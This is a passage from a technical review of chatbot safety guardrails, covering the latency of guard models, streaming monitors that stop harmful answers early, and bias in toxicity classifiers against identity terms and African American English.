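- a RoBERTa classifier with 125 million parameters does 8% as much if it reads the latest 510 tokens every ten tokens, and 0.3% if it reads seven overlapping windows once.

These figures overstate the guard's share of the running cost, because chips process many tokens at once more efficiently than they generate tokens one at a time. The ranking should still hold, and the schedule can matter more than the choice of model.

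A probe that uses activations the language model has already computed doesn't need a separate pass over the text. Llorente-Saguer found that such a probe added 4 milliseconds, compared with 26 when the language model had to be run just for the check. The test used a laptop graphics chip, language models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and prompts instead of answers. Developers who use a language model through another company's service usually can't see its activations, and a new language model needs a new probe.

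### Measured times

In the widest comparison, *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) timed 22 checkers on two groups of five datasets. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and its two products were the fastest in both groups. They don't state the hardware, the text lengths or the batch size (how many texts a checker processes at once). Yu and colleagues also timed systems they had built, as did Kavumba and colleagues, while Llorente-Saguer timed other developers' guard models.

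| Checker | Time | Hardware | Text | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt's small classifier | 38–42 ms | Not stated | Not stated | Kuamr and colleagues |
| Vijil's encoder for prompt attacks | 56–76 ms | Not stated | Not stated | Kuamr and colleagues |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 259–283 ms | Hosted | Not stated | Kuamr and colleagues |
| Llama Guard | 959–1,540 ms | Not stated | Not stated | Kuamr and colleagues |
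| GPT-4o, short prompt | 966–1,040 ms | Hosted | Not stated | Kuamr and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 4.3–4.8 s | Hosted | Not stated | Kuamr and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first | 7.9–8.6 s | Hosted | Not stated | Kuamr and colleagues |
| WildGuard | 50 ms | RTX 3090 | Prompts | Llorente-Saguer |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74 ms | RTX 3090 | Prompts | Llorente-Saguer |
| ShieldGemma | 90 ms | RTX 3090 | Prompts | Llorente-Saguer |
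| SentGuard | 36 ms | Not stated | Answers averaging 160 tokens | Yu and colleagues |
| StreamGuard, 0.3 to 8 billion parameters | 2.4–9.5 ms per token | H100 | Tokens 1,025 to 2,048 | Kavumba and colleagues |

The RTX 3090 is a consumer graphics card from 2020, and the H100 is a data-centre chip. StreamGuard's times are short partly because it uses cached states and processes one new token per decision.

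Differences in set-up can affect delay more than differences between models. Llama Guard took 13 to 21 times as long in Enkrypt's test as Llama Guard 3 did on the RTX 3090. Within Enkrypt's test, a guard model called ThinkGuard averaged 3.7 seconds on one group of datasets and 0.5 seconds on the other, and the paper doesn't explain why. Newer versions of the language models in that test have come out, so its times for hosted models are out of date. The broader finding that reasoning adds delay is more reliable, because a model that writes out its reasoning has to generate many tokens before it reaches a verdict. Asking GPT-4o to reason first made it more than four times slower.

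A model generating 50 tokens per second produces a ten-token chunk every 200 milliseconds, so each check must finish within that time to keep up. The small classifiers and the guard models on the RTX 3090 would meet that limit on texts as short as those in the tests. At 1.54 seconds per call, Llama Guard would need chunks of at least 77 tokens. Claude with reasoning would need about 430, so it is too slow to check each sentence but could review flagged answers later.

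Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* documents its method more fully. The firm ran the guard models on B200-class chips, which are newer than the H100, and timed 450 prompts per model, one request at a time. It called OpenAI's endpoint over the internet, so only that timing includes network time. The firm left the chatbot's answer blank, so these timings, too, cover only prompts. NVIDIA, which makes several of the tested models, was a partner in the benchmark, though Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent.

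Checking one request at a time gives the shortest delay for that request, but a busy service usually groups requests into batches. A chip can then handle more texts per second at a lower cost per text, though a text may have to wait for its batch to start. Batching can also save time when checking the windows of a finished answer. A graphics chip may score seven windows together in little more time than one, whereas an ordinary processor may need nearly seven times as long.

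None of these tests measured how long unbiased-toxic-roberta takes to check long answers. A developer can measure this in an afternoon by running it on stored replies, using the product's own hardware. The slowest 1% of calls matter as much as the average, because one slow check delays every sentence after it.

### Stopping an answer early

Checking during generation can also stop a harmful answer before it is finished. Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor reads the prompt and each new token, and stops the answer once it has classified a set number of tokens (k) as harmful.

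To train the monitor, the researchers collected 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. The monitor learned from these word labels and from a label for the whole answer, with a penalty if the two levels contradicted each other. The penalty encourages it to recognise early words that tend to lead to a harmful answer.

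The version with 1.5 billion parameters had a macro-F1 of 97.9%, compared with 98.2% for a detector of the same size that read complete answers. On average, the monitor needed the first 18% of a harmful answer's tokens. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%.

These answers were easier to stop early than most toxic answers would be. In a typical harmful answer, 46% of the sentences were harmful and they were spread evenly, so the harm was usually detectable from the opening. The monitor could also read the prompt, which was harmful for 99% of the harmful answers. A monitor that has read only the first 18% of a polite 2,000-token answer cannot detect a single insult at token 1,800.

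Early stopping works much worse with a detector trained only on complete texts. Li and colleagues also ran such detectors on every partial answer. The false positive rate rose from 3% on complete answers to 9% for ModernBERT, and from 7% to 37% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Unbiased-toxic-roberta was trained on complete comments, so a developer who runs it on unfinished sentences should expect some increase in false positives too.

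False alarms add up when a guard checks an answer repeatedly as it is generated, as they do when a long answer is checked in windows. Under the usual rule, an answer counts as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies this rule to three streaming guards.

Yu and colleagues found similar problems on their own benchmark, StreamSafe. When run after each chunk, the version of Qwen3Guard designed for complete answers wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers at some point. The streaming version wrongly flagged 13%. SentGuard, which was trained partly on unfinished answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% across five benchmarks while catching 90.5% of unsafe answers within two chunks. StreamSafe is one of the five, and SentGuard was trained on data from the same sources.

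Even a false positive rate of 7.4% would be too high for most products. If 1% of 10,000 answers were unsafe, SentGuard would stop about 730 harmless answers and at most 100 unsafe ones. The rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, since some of the benchmarks include safe answers that look harmful.

Requiring more evidence before stopping reduces false alarms. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small k for children's products and a larger one for customer service, where an interrupted answer does more damage. In StreamGuard's tests, an answer similarly counts as unsafe only after two unsafe judgements in a row.

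### Forecasting harm from a partial answer

Most streaming guards look for the point where an answer becomes unsafe. StreamGuard instead predicts how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For example, the opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most completions would contain them.

Kavumba and colleagues created the training targets by simulation. They took a partial answer, had four language models write four continuations each, and scored the 16 completed answers with Qwen3Guard. The target is the average:

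target = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16) / 16

If four completions are fully harmful and twelve are harmless, the target is 0.25. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the original answer was harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless. Since the targets come from the completions, nobody has to mark the exact word where the harm begins.

The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and streaming Qwen3Guard on 813 unsafe answers. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harm began. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

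| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Streaming Qwen3Guard | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The improvement is modest, and the test provides little evidence about harm deep inside a long answer, because in 91% of the examples the harm began in the first sentence. Even an on-time flag may come too late if the user sees each token as it appears and has already read most of the sentence. If a buffer released only complete sentences, the same flag would hide the whole sentence.

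A more cautious forecast catches more harm but blocks more harmless text. Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average raised on-time flags to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%. In the example with four harmful completions, the target would rise from 0.25 to 1, so the guard would learn to give a one-in-four risk the same score as certain harm.

The continuations come from four language models other than the chatbot that the guard will check. A careful chatbot might refuse after a risky opening where one of those four would comply, making the forecast too high. A guard that acts on a forecast can also stop an answer that has not yet broken any rule.

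### What early stopping costs

Stopping an answer doesn't remove what the user has already read. Harmful answers in the data of Li and colleagues averaged about 416 words, so without a buffer, a monitor that stops one after 18% has let through roughly 75 words. A buffer holds back the latest chunk, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't withdraw chunks that passed an earlier check. Only holding back the whole answer avoids this, but then the user has the 40-second wait.

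Stopping an answer early also means judging it without the text that would have followed. In the earlier example of a history lesson that condemns a racist quotation, a streaming guard has to classify the quotation before the chatbot has written the condemnation, so a larger window doesn't help. A false alarm is also more disruptive at this stage than before the answer is displayed, because the answer breaks off while the user is reading it.

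The reason to stop harmful answers early is to protect users, because doing so saves little computation when such answers are rare. SentGuard stopped unsafe answers after 5% to 27% of their tokens, depending on the benchmark, and saved between 64 and 451 tokens per answer. But if 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and a guard stops each after 18% of its tokens, it saves only about 0.8% of all the tokens the chatbot would have written. By the rough calculation above, running a 4-billion-parameter guard with cached states adds about 6% to the work of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, which outweighs that saving.

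A guardrail can recover some of the lost context by pausing the display at the first flag instead of ending the answer. The language model keeps writing into the hidden buffer, and the guard checks the flagged passage again once it can read what follows. SentGuard's third label, "uncertain", can trigger this continued monitoring. At 50 tokens per second, waiting for another 100 tokens takes two seconds, and only users with flagged answers have to wait.

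## False alarms on text that names identity groups

A guardrail raises more false alarms on some subjects than on others. A toxicity classifier may give "I am a gay man" a much higher score than "I am a straight man", though neither sentence insults anyone. In Shen and colleagues' test of chatbot outputs, unbiased-toxic-roberta wrongly flagged about 29% of the harmless outputs, all of which discussed an identity group. A product with that error rate would block or interrupt many ordinary answers about religion, sexuality and disability.

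### How an identity word becomes a sign of abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced these false alarms to the training data. They found that an early classifier, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

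Those figures give a rough estimate of how often comments containing "gay" were labeled toxic. About 9.6% of the comments in the test sample were toxic, so 100,000 comments would include 9,600 toxic ones, and 288 of those would contain "gay". In total, 500 of the 100,000 comments would contain the word, so about 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic. The last column below applies the same calculation to other words.

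| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

A classifier can lower its training loss by using such a pattern. Going from 9.6% to 58% multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 13, which corresponds to adding 2.5 to the raw number z. If the network simply added 2.5 to z when the word appeared, a sentence that scored 0.12 without the word would score about 0.63 with it.

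A network can learn from examples that the word is harmless in most contexts, but by the same estimate, the whole training set had only about 270 harmless comments with "gay". Short sentences are especially prone to the error because they contain few other words to lower the score and because toxic comments tend to be short.

### Adding harmless examples

As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They added passages until the share of toxic comments among texts with each word was no higher than in the data as a whole, and did this separately for short and long texts. They needed only 4,620 passages.

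To test the retrained classifier, they built 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by filling templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" with about 50 identity words. They then added up the differences between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate. This total fell by 29%, and the equivalent total for misses fell by 16%. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead made the false positive differences slightly larger, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the extra data.

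Jigsaw built this remedy into Perspective and later devoted the 2019 Kaggle competition behind unbiased-toxic-roberta to the problem. The "unbiased" in the name describes an aim, and Detoxify's documentation still includes a warning of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups", as Hartmann and colleagues point out in their review of Perspective.

### Measures of bias

The simplest measure is the false positive rate by group, the share of harmless texts about a group that the guardrail flags. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, divide it by the overall rate:

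suppression ratio = false positive rate for the group / overall false positive rate

If a guardrail flags 2% of all harmless texts and 3% of harmless texts about Muslims, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A guardrail with rates of 20% and 30% has the same ratio but wrongly blocks ten times as many texts. The ratio lets developers compare strict and lenient guardrails, but they also need the rates themselves.

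False positive rates depend on the threshold, but Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three measures that do not depend on it. Each is an AUC computed on toxic and harmless texts, and the three differ in whether the toxic texts, the harmless texts or both mention a given identity group.

| Measure | Toxic text | Harmless text | What a low value means |
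|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier confuses abuse of the group with harmless mentions of it |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Any other | About the group | Harmless mentions of the group outscore abuse elsewhere, so false alarms are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | About the group | Any other | Abuse of the group scores below harmless text elsewhere, so misses are likely |

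Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model and to the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the added harmless examples. On template sentences, the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual", so it almost always scored toxic sentences containing the word above harmless ones containing it. But its BPSN AUC for the word was 0.43, which means that a random harmless sentence containing "homosexual" outscored a random toxic sentence about another group more often than not. Any single threshold would therefore have produced many errors. By the sixth version, the BPSN AUC had risen from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

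The remedy helped much less on real text. Jigsaw had crowd workers label 450,000 website comments for the groups they mentioned, including indirect mentions such as "same-sex marriage". On comments under 100 characters, which are shorter than most chatbot answers, the sixth version beat the first for most groups. On comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little. Jigsaw had concentrated the new examples among short texts and added none for some groups, such as Black and Asian people, whose results did not improve.

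A classifier can have a perfect AUC and still score some harmless sentences higher than others, which can matter for a guardrail. In the sixth version, harmless template sentences with the word "black" almost never outscored toxic ones, but another of the researchers' measures implies that they outscored other harmless sentences about 82% of the time. A guardrail with a low threshold could therefore flag more of the sentences with "black" than of the other harmless ones, though one with a high threshold would pass them all.

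### Swapping one word

An identity-swap test changes only the group named in a sentence and compares the scores. In this invented example, a classifier scores three harmless sentences, each with "gay" and then with "straight".

| Sentence | "gay" | "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| The new maths teacher is a ___ man. | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| My brother is ___ and got married in May. | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| She wrote a novel about a ___ couple. | 0.29 | 0.12 |

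The two scores in each row differ by 0.15 to 0.18, but the effect on users depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the guardrail blocks the sentence about the gay teacher and passes the one about the straight teacher, but the swap changes no other decision. At 0.25, it blocks both sentences about the teacher, and the swap changes the decisions on the sentences about the brother and the novel. At 0.7, all six sentences pass.

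Hartmann and colleagues ran this test in their audit of five commercial services. They chose 34 pairs of neutral terms, such as "Muslim" and "Christian" or "woman" and "man", and swapped them in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 posts from HateXplain. Sentences about gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people scored higher than their counterparts in every service and in both sets of texts. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24. An increase of that size would push a harmless sentence that scored from 0.26 to 0.49 with "straight" across a threshold of 0.5.

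The results for other groups were mixed. Amazon's service showed the largest increases, for terms for Muslims and Jews, while OpenAI's endpoint appeared the least biased overall. The effects for women and Black people were small, and terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than terms for white people. The swaps moved scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already pushed the score close to 1.

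A swap test isolates the effect of a word better than a comparison of error rates across groups, which can differ because one group's texts are harder to judge. But it works only if the two sentences should get the same score. For example, "Straight people deserve equal rights too" can be a sneer, while the same sentence with "gay" is a plain statement. The test also covers only the words on its list. The audit had 31 sentence pairs about disability, too few for a firm result.

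### What the services flagged

Error rates on real and machine-written texts show much larger failures. The audit included 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, 200 hateful and 200 harmless. Google's Natural Language API flagged 385 of them, which must include at least 185 of the harmless ones (92.5%). It also flagged nearly everything about disabled people in that dataset, with a false positive rate that reached 99%. Some ToxiGen labels are doubtful, but mislabelled texts could hardly explain a failure of this size.

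The swap test had not predicted these false alarms, since Google's scores rose only modestly when a sentence named a minority religion. Other words that often appear alongside mentions of those groups may have caused many of the false alarms.

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, which hides parts of a text to estimate how much each word contributes to the score. "Gay", "jews", "hindu" and "islam" were among the words that contributed most to false alarms. Two researchers then read a sample of 928 false alarms and sorted them by cause. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of those from Microsoft, 20% from Amazon and 6% from Perspective. Replies that condemned hate accounted for 6% to 9% for every service.

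HateCheck, a set of functional tests that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, separated harmless mentions of identity groups from real attacks. According to the audit's summary, Perspective had fewer failures than the research models of the time, but it had serious trouble with reclaimed slurs and with replies that condemn hate. Perspective sometimes over-flagged particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any. HateCheck did not cover implicit hate.

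Proebsting and colleagues designed their study around the use of chatbots to write stories. They tested five services, including OpenAI's endpoint and a hosted Llama Guard, on seven datasets, two of which describe films and television shows. Harmless texts about seven of nine identity groups had a higher false positive rate than texts overall. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The seven groups included men and white people, so part of the problem may be that any mention of identity raises scores.

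The services made fewer of these errors on the longer, creative texts than on short posts. The categories flagged followed stereotypes. Texts about disability tended to trigger the self-harm category, texts about sexual orientation the sexual category, and texts about non-Christian religions the hate category. Adding categories to a guardrail can therefore create new kinds of false alarm for particular groups.

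### Missed hate against the same groups

A classifier that relies on identity words also misses hate that doesn't use them. The word "gay" raises the score of "Gay couples can now marry here", but "People like that shouldn't be allowed near children" contains no identity word, even if the conversation makes clear whom the speaker means. The audit found that all five services over-flagged content that named LGBTQ people and under-detected implicit hate against them.

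Hartmann and colleagues also sorted 1,086 misses by cause. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of them, depending on the service. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target by a paraphrase or a coded name that the service did not recognise. Friendly words such as "brave" and "lucky" lowered some scores, so a condescending remark about disabled people could pass.

For some groups, missed hate speech is a bigger problem than false alarms. The services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's also often missed hate against Asian and Latino people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that abuse of these groups is rare in the training data, so the classifiers never learned to recognise it.

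A swap test on harmless sentences can make a classifier that misses hate against a group look good, because it gives sentences naming that group lower scores. In one of the audit's examples, "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 on average across the services, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun". If the word "Asian" also lowered the score of a hateful sentence from 0.55 to 0.45, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. Judging how a guardrail treats a group therefore requires its recall for hate against that group as well as its false positive rate.

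The suppression ratio also doesn't measure how much hate a classifier misses, as Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately measured only harmless texts because they wanted to know whose stories a guardrail would block. A developer who used their measure alone could improve the result by flagging fewer texts about the group, without seeing how much hate against the group then got through.

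### Equal flag rates

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires a guardrail to flag the same share of texts about every group. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, used it to compare four services, which were OpenAI's endpoint, Google's service, Clarifai's service and Perspective. They took comments from Jigsaw's identity-labelled data and compared those about a majority group, such as heterosexual people, with those about all other groups in the same category.

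The gap was largest for sexual orientation in all four services. OpenAI's flag rates differed by 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Among comments that mentioned both a gender and a sexual orientation, the gap for sexual orientation was 17.1 points.

Part of such a gap can be correct. In Jigsaw's data, people labelled 28.4% of the comments about homosexuality as toxic, compared with 22.8% of those about heterosexuality and 8% of all comments. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would have a gap of about 5.6 points between the first two groups. OpenAI's gap is more than twice that, though the comparison is rough because Achara and Chhabra selected and grouped the comments differently.

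A guardrail can also reach parity while performing badly. One that blocks everything has perfect parity, and so does one that decides by coin flip, which Achara and Chhabra included as their "always fair" baseline. Google's service came closest to parity, but it flagged a much larger share of the comments than the others did.

### When fairness criteria conflict

Comparing error rates avoids these faults, because the false positive rate covers only harmless texts and recall covers only toxic ones. A developer might want both rates to be equal across groups, and might also want a score of 0.7 to mean the same thing whichever group a text mentions. An imperfect classifier can't fully meet all three goals when base rates differ between groups. Dixon and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan on such trade-offs. A short calculation shows why the goals conflict.

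Let π be the share of a group's texts that are toxic, a the average score of the toxic ones and b the average score of the harmless ones. If the score is calibrated for that group, its average over all the group's texts equals π:

π = π × a + (1 − π) × b

Solving for b gives

b = (1 − a) × π / (1 − π)

In Jigsaw's data, 8% of all comments and 28% of comments about homosexuality are toxic. If the average score equals the base rate in each case, and toxic comments average 0.7 in both, then harmless comments average 0.026 overall and 0.117 when they are about homosexuality. The harmless averages can match only if the base rates are equal or if toxic comments average 1, which would mean that every toxic comment scored 1 and every harmless one scored 0.

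A similar conflict arises once the guardrail applies a threshold. If recall were 80% and the false positive rate 3% for both sets of comments, 70% of all flags would be correct, compared with 91% of flags on comments about homosexuality. The guardrail would have to flag 13% of the harmless comments about homosexuality to lower that 91% to 70% at the same recall.

Equal error rates seem the better goal for a guardrail that blocks answers, because a user who loses a harmless answer about gay history isn't helped if most other flags on the subject were right. Precision matters more when people review the flags, because it determines how much of their time is wasted on false alarms.

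The conflict may also be milder for chatbots than for comment sections. The 28% reflects how often strangers abuse gay people on news sites, and few chatbots write abuse nearly that often. If 0.3% of a chatbot's replies about one group and 0.1% of its other replies were toxic, calibrated scores would average close to zero for harmless replies of both kinds. If a classifier's average scores for these harmless replies still differed widely, most of the gap would be classifier error, which a developer could reduce without giving up calibration.

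Dixon and colleagues add that a biased score need not lead to unfair treatment. If a website deletes comments that score above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If moderators review every comment and start with the highest scores, the same people get theirs published sooner. The harm of a guardrail's false alarm likewise depends on what the flag triggers.

### Moving a shared threshold

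Suppose a classifier gives inflated scores to texts that name one group. This invented table compares four thresholds for the same classifier.

| Threshold | False positive rate, other texts | False positive rate, texts about the group | Difference | Ratio | Recall for hate against the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 12% | 9 points | 4 | 75% |
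| 0.7 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.9 nearly eliminates the difference but more than triples the ratio, so auditors using different measures could disagree about whether the guardrail had become fairer. Far fewer people would have a harmless answer blocked, but the guardrail would miss 80% of the hate against the same group.

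Real services don't always follow this pattern. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective's parity gap narrowed but Google's widened. If a service flags most texts about every group, its flag rates can't differ much between groups. Differences can appear once a higher threshold lets some of those texts through.

### Separate thresholds

A developer could instead set a higher threshold for texts about the affected group. In the invented table, the threshold would have to be between 0.7 and 0.9 to match the 3% false positive rate of other texts. Recall for hate against the group would fall from 75% to between 20% and 55%. People in the group would get fewer wrongly blocked answers but also less protection.

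Separate thresholds are easiest to defend as a correction to the scores. If a raw score of 0.7 means a 20% chance of toxicity in texts about gay people and a 40% chance in other texts, a single raw threshold treats texts with the same risk differently. The cost rule sets one threshold on the probability, which the developer then converts into a different raw score for each group. This requires enough labelled texts about each group to measure how raw scores relate to the probability of toxicity.

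The guardrail also has to detect which group a text is about. Unbiased-toxic-roberta's nine identity labels could help, but they cover only some groups, and many texts mention more than one. An abusive user could exploit the rule by naming a group in a prompt so that the output gets the more lenient threshold.

### More balanced data

Adding training examples addresses the cause of the false alarms, and the guardrail doesn't have to detect groups when it runs. Perspective's results suggest that the examples have to resemble the text the guardrail will check. For a chatbot, that means long, harmless answers about each group, including fiction, history and replies that condemn hate.

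Adding only harmless examples that mention identity groups does not teach a classifier to recognize politely worded bigotry. Dixon and colleagues found that adding such examples did not make miss rates more uneven across identity words, but their toxic test sentences were blunt, such as "I hate all ___". Developers should therefore also add examples of implicit hate against the same groups, especially groups for which the original data contains little abuse.

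### Written policies

When a guard model reads a written policy, a developer could try to reduce these false alarms by stating that naming a group or reclaiming a slur is allowed. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this approach on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

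None of the nine systems tested, including Perspective and four moderation systems, agreed reliably with the communities. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the posts, and was at or below zero for nearly every system on the slur against Black people. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but the test put it at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for conversations with chatbots. The annotators were also told to assume that each post's author belonged to the group, which is information the post alone lacks.

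Chance and Chang then added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which Chance and Chang attribute to lower scores in general rather than to the model distinguishing the two uses better. The added sentence therefore had much the same effect as a higher threshold, and they warn that the guardrail would miss more real abuse.

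Explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use also brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the communities' judgements, but made Llama 3 and an older chatbot model worse. A written exception is easy to try, but a developer has to test it on both reclaimed and derogatory uses.

Such a test needs many examples for each group. If a guardrail wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies about a group, a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing no false alarms. A sample of 1,000 harmless replies per group would produce about 30 false alarms at a rate of 3% and about ten at a rate of 1%, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. Measuring recall requires a separate sample of hateful texts about each group, including some that name the group and some that don't.

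## False alarms on dialect

A toxicity classifier can also raise false alarms on sentences that name no group. "She at the library studying" means the same as "She is at the library studying", and neither is rude. If the first scores higher, the wording is the cause. An identity-swap test can't find this error because there is no identity word to swap. Hartmann and colleagues note that the HateCheck tests also left out dialects.

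Most of the research concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many African Americans use. Its ordinary features include leaving out "is" and using double negatives, as in "I ain't bothering nobody", an example from *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025). Other expressions sound rude mainly to outsiders. "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday", but *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored the first sentence at 95% for toxicity and the second at 6%. Perspective also scored a friendly greeting with an in-group form of a racial slur at 90%, compared with 7% for "What's up, bro!"

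### How a dialect becomes a sign of abuse

The problem starts when researchers collect training data. Abuse is rare, so they often search Twitter for words from lists of offensive terms. AAE speakers use some of those words casually, so the search also brings in many harmless AAE tweets.

Raters who don't know the dialect then misread some of these tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that in the 2021 survey by Sap and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

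Suppose AAE speakers would call 10% of tweets toxic in both AAE and standard English, but the raters call 10% of the standard English tweets and 30% of the AAE tweets toxic. The odds of a toxic label are then 3.9 times as high for AAE, enough to raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 in standard English to 0.62 in AAE. These scores match the training labels, so a test set labeled by the same raters would not reveal the problem.

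The effect can spread to features that no rater objected to. If "ain't" often appears in the same tweets as a word that raters dislike, a classifier may learn to raise the score a little for "ain't" too.

### The 2019 studies

Sap and colleagues used two sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets' locations and US census data. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

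They then trained a classifier on each set. The first classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English, the variety that the statistical model associates with white users. Yet its accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). The two AAE figures imply that raters had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, so there were few harmless ones to get wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

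Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained the same simple word-based classifier separately on five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran each version on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled AAE and 14.5 million by users whose language was white-aligned.

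| Training data | Label | AAE-type tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Golbeck (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The gap appeared in all five, although its size varied a lot. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the data in the last row, and the classifier trained on their labels still flagged AAE-type tweets almost twice as often, which suggests that people with expertise in abuse may still be unfamiliar with the dialect.

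### Is the gap real?

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these comparisons. Nobody knew the race of the people who wrote the tweets or had judged whether the tweets were abusive. The dialect model relies on word frequencies, and some of the words it associates with Black users may be the same ones the classifiers associate with abuse. If so, part of the gap comes from how the researchers sorted the tweets.

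Sap and colleagues partly answered this by using a second collection, in which 4,132 Twitter users stated their race or ethnicity. Tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be classed as offensive as those by white users. The ratio was about 2 when the researchers inferred dialect from the text. The gap would be smaller partly because race is only a rough stand-in for dialect, since many African Americans tweet in standard English.

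A harder objection is that one sample may contain more swearing, which a classifier that detects swearing should flag more often. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps became smaller and a few reversed. Among tweets with the in-group form of the slur, one classifier labeled 58% of the AAE-type tweets hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on Founta's data labeled 7.4% of the AAE-type tweets hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn, and nearly all their correlations remained. The main exception was the label "hateful" in the larger dataset, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when tweets containing the in-group slur were removed.

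Swearing therefore explains some of the gap, but controlling for it can also remove part of the bias from the measurement. In "I saw his ass yesterday", the supposed profanity is part of a phrase that works much like the pronoun "him". Whether a flag on that sentence is a false alarm depends on the product's policy. A children's tutor might reasonably block the word in any dialect, but a policy against abuse gives no reason to block it.

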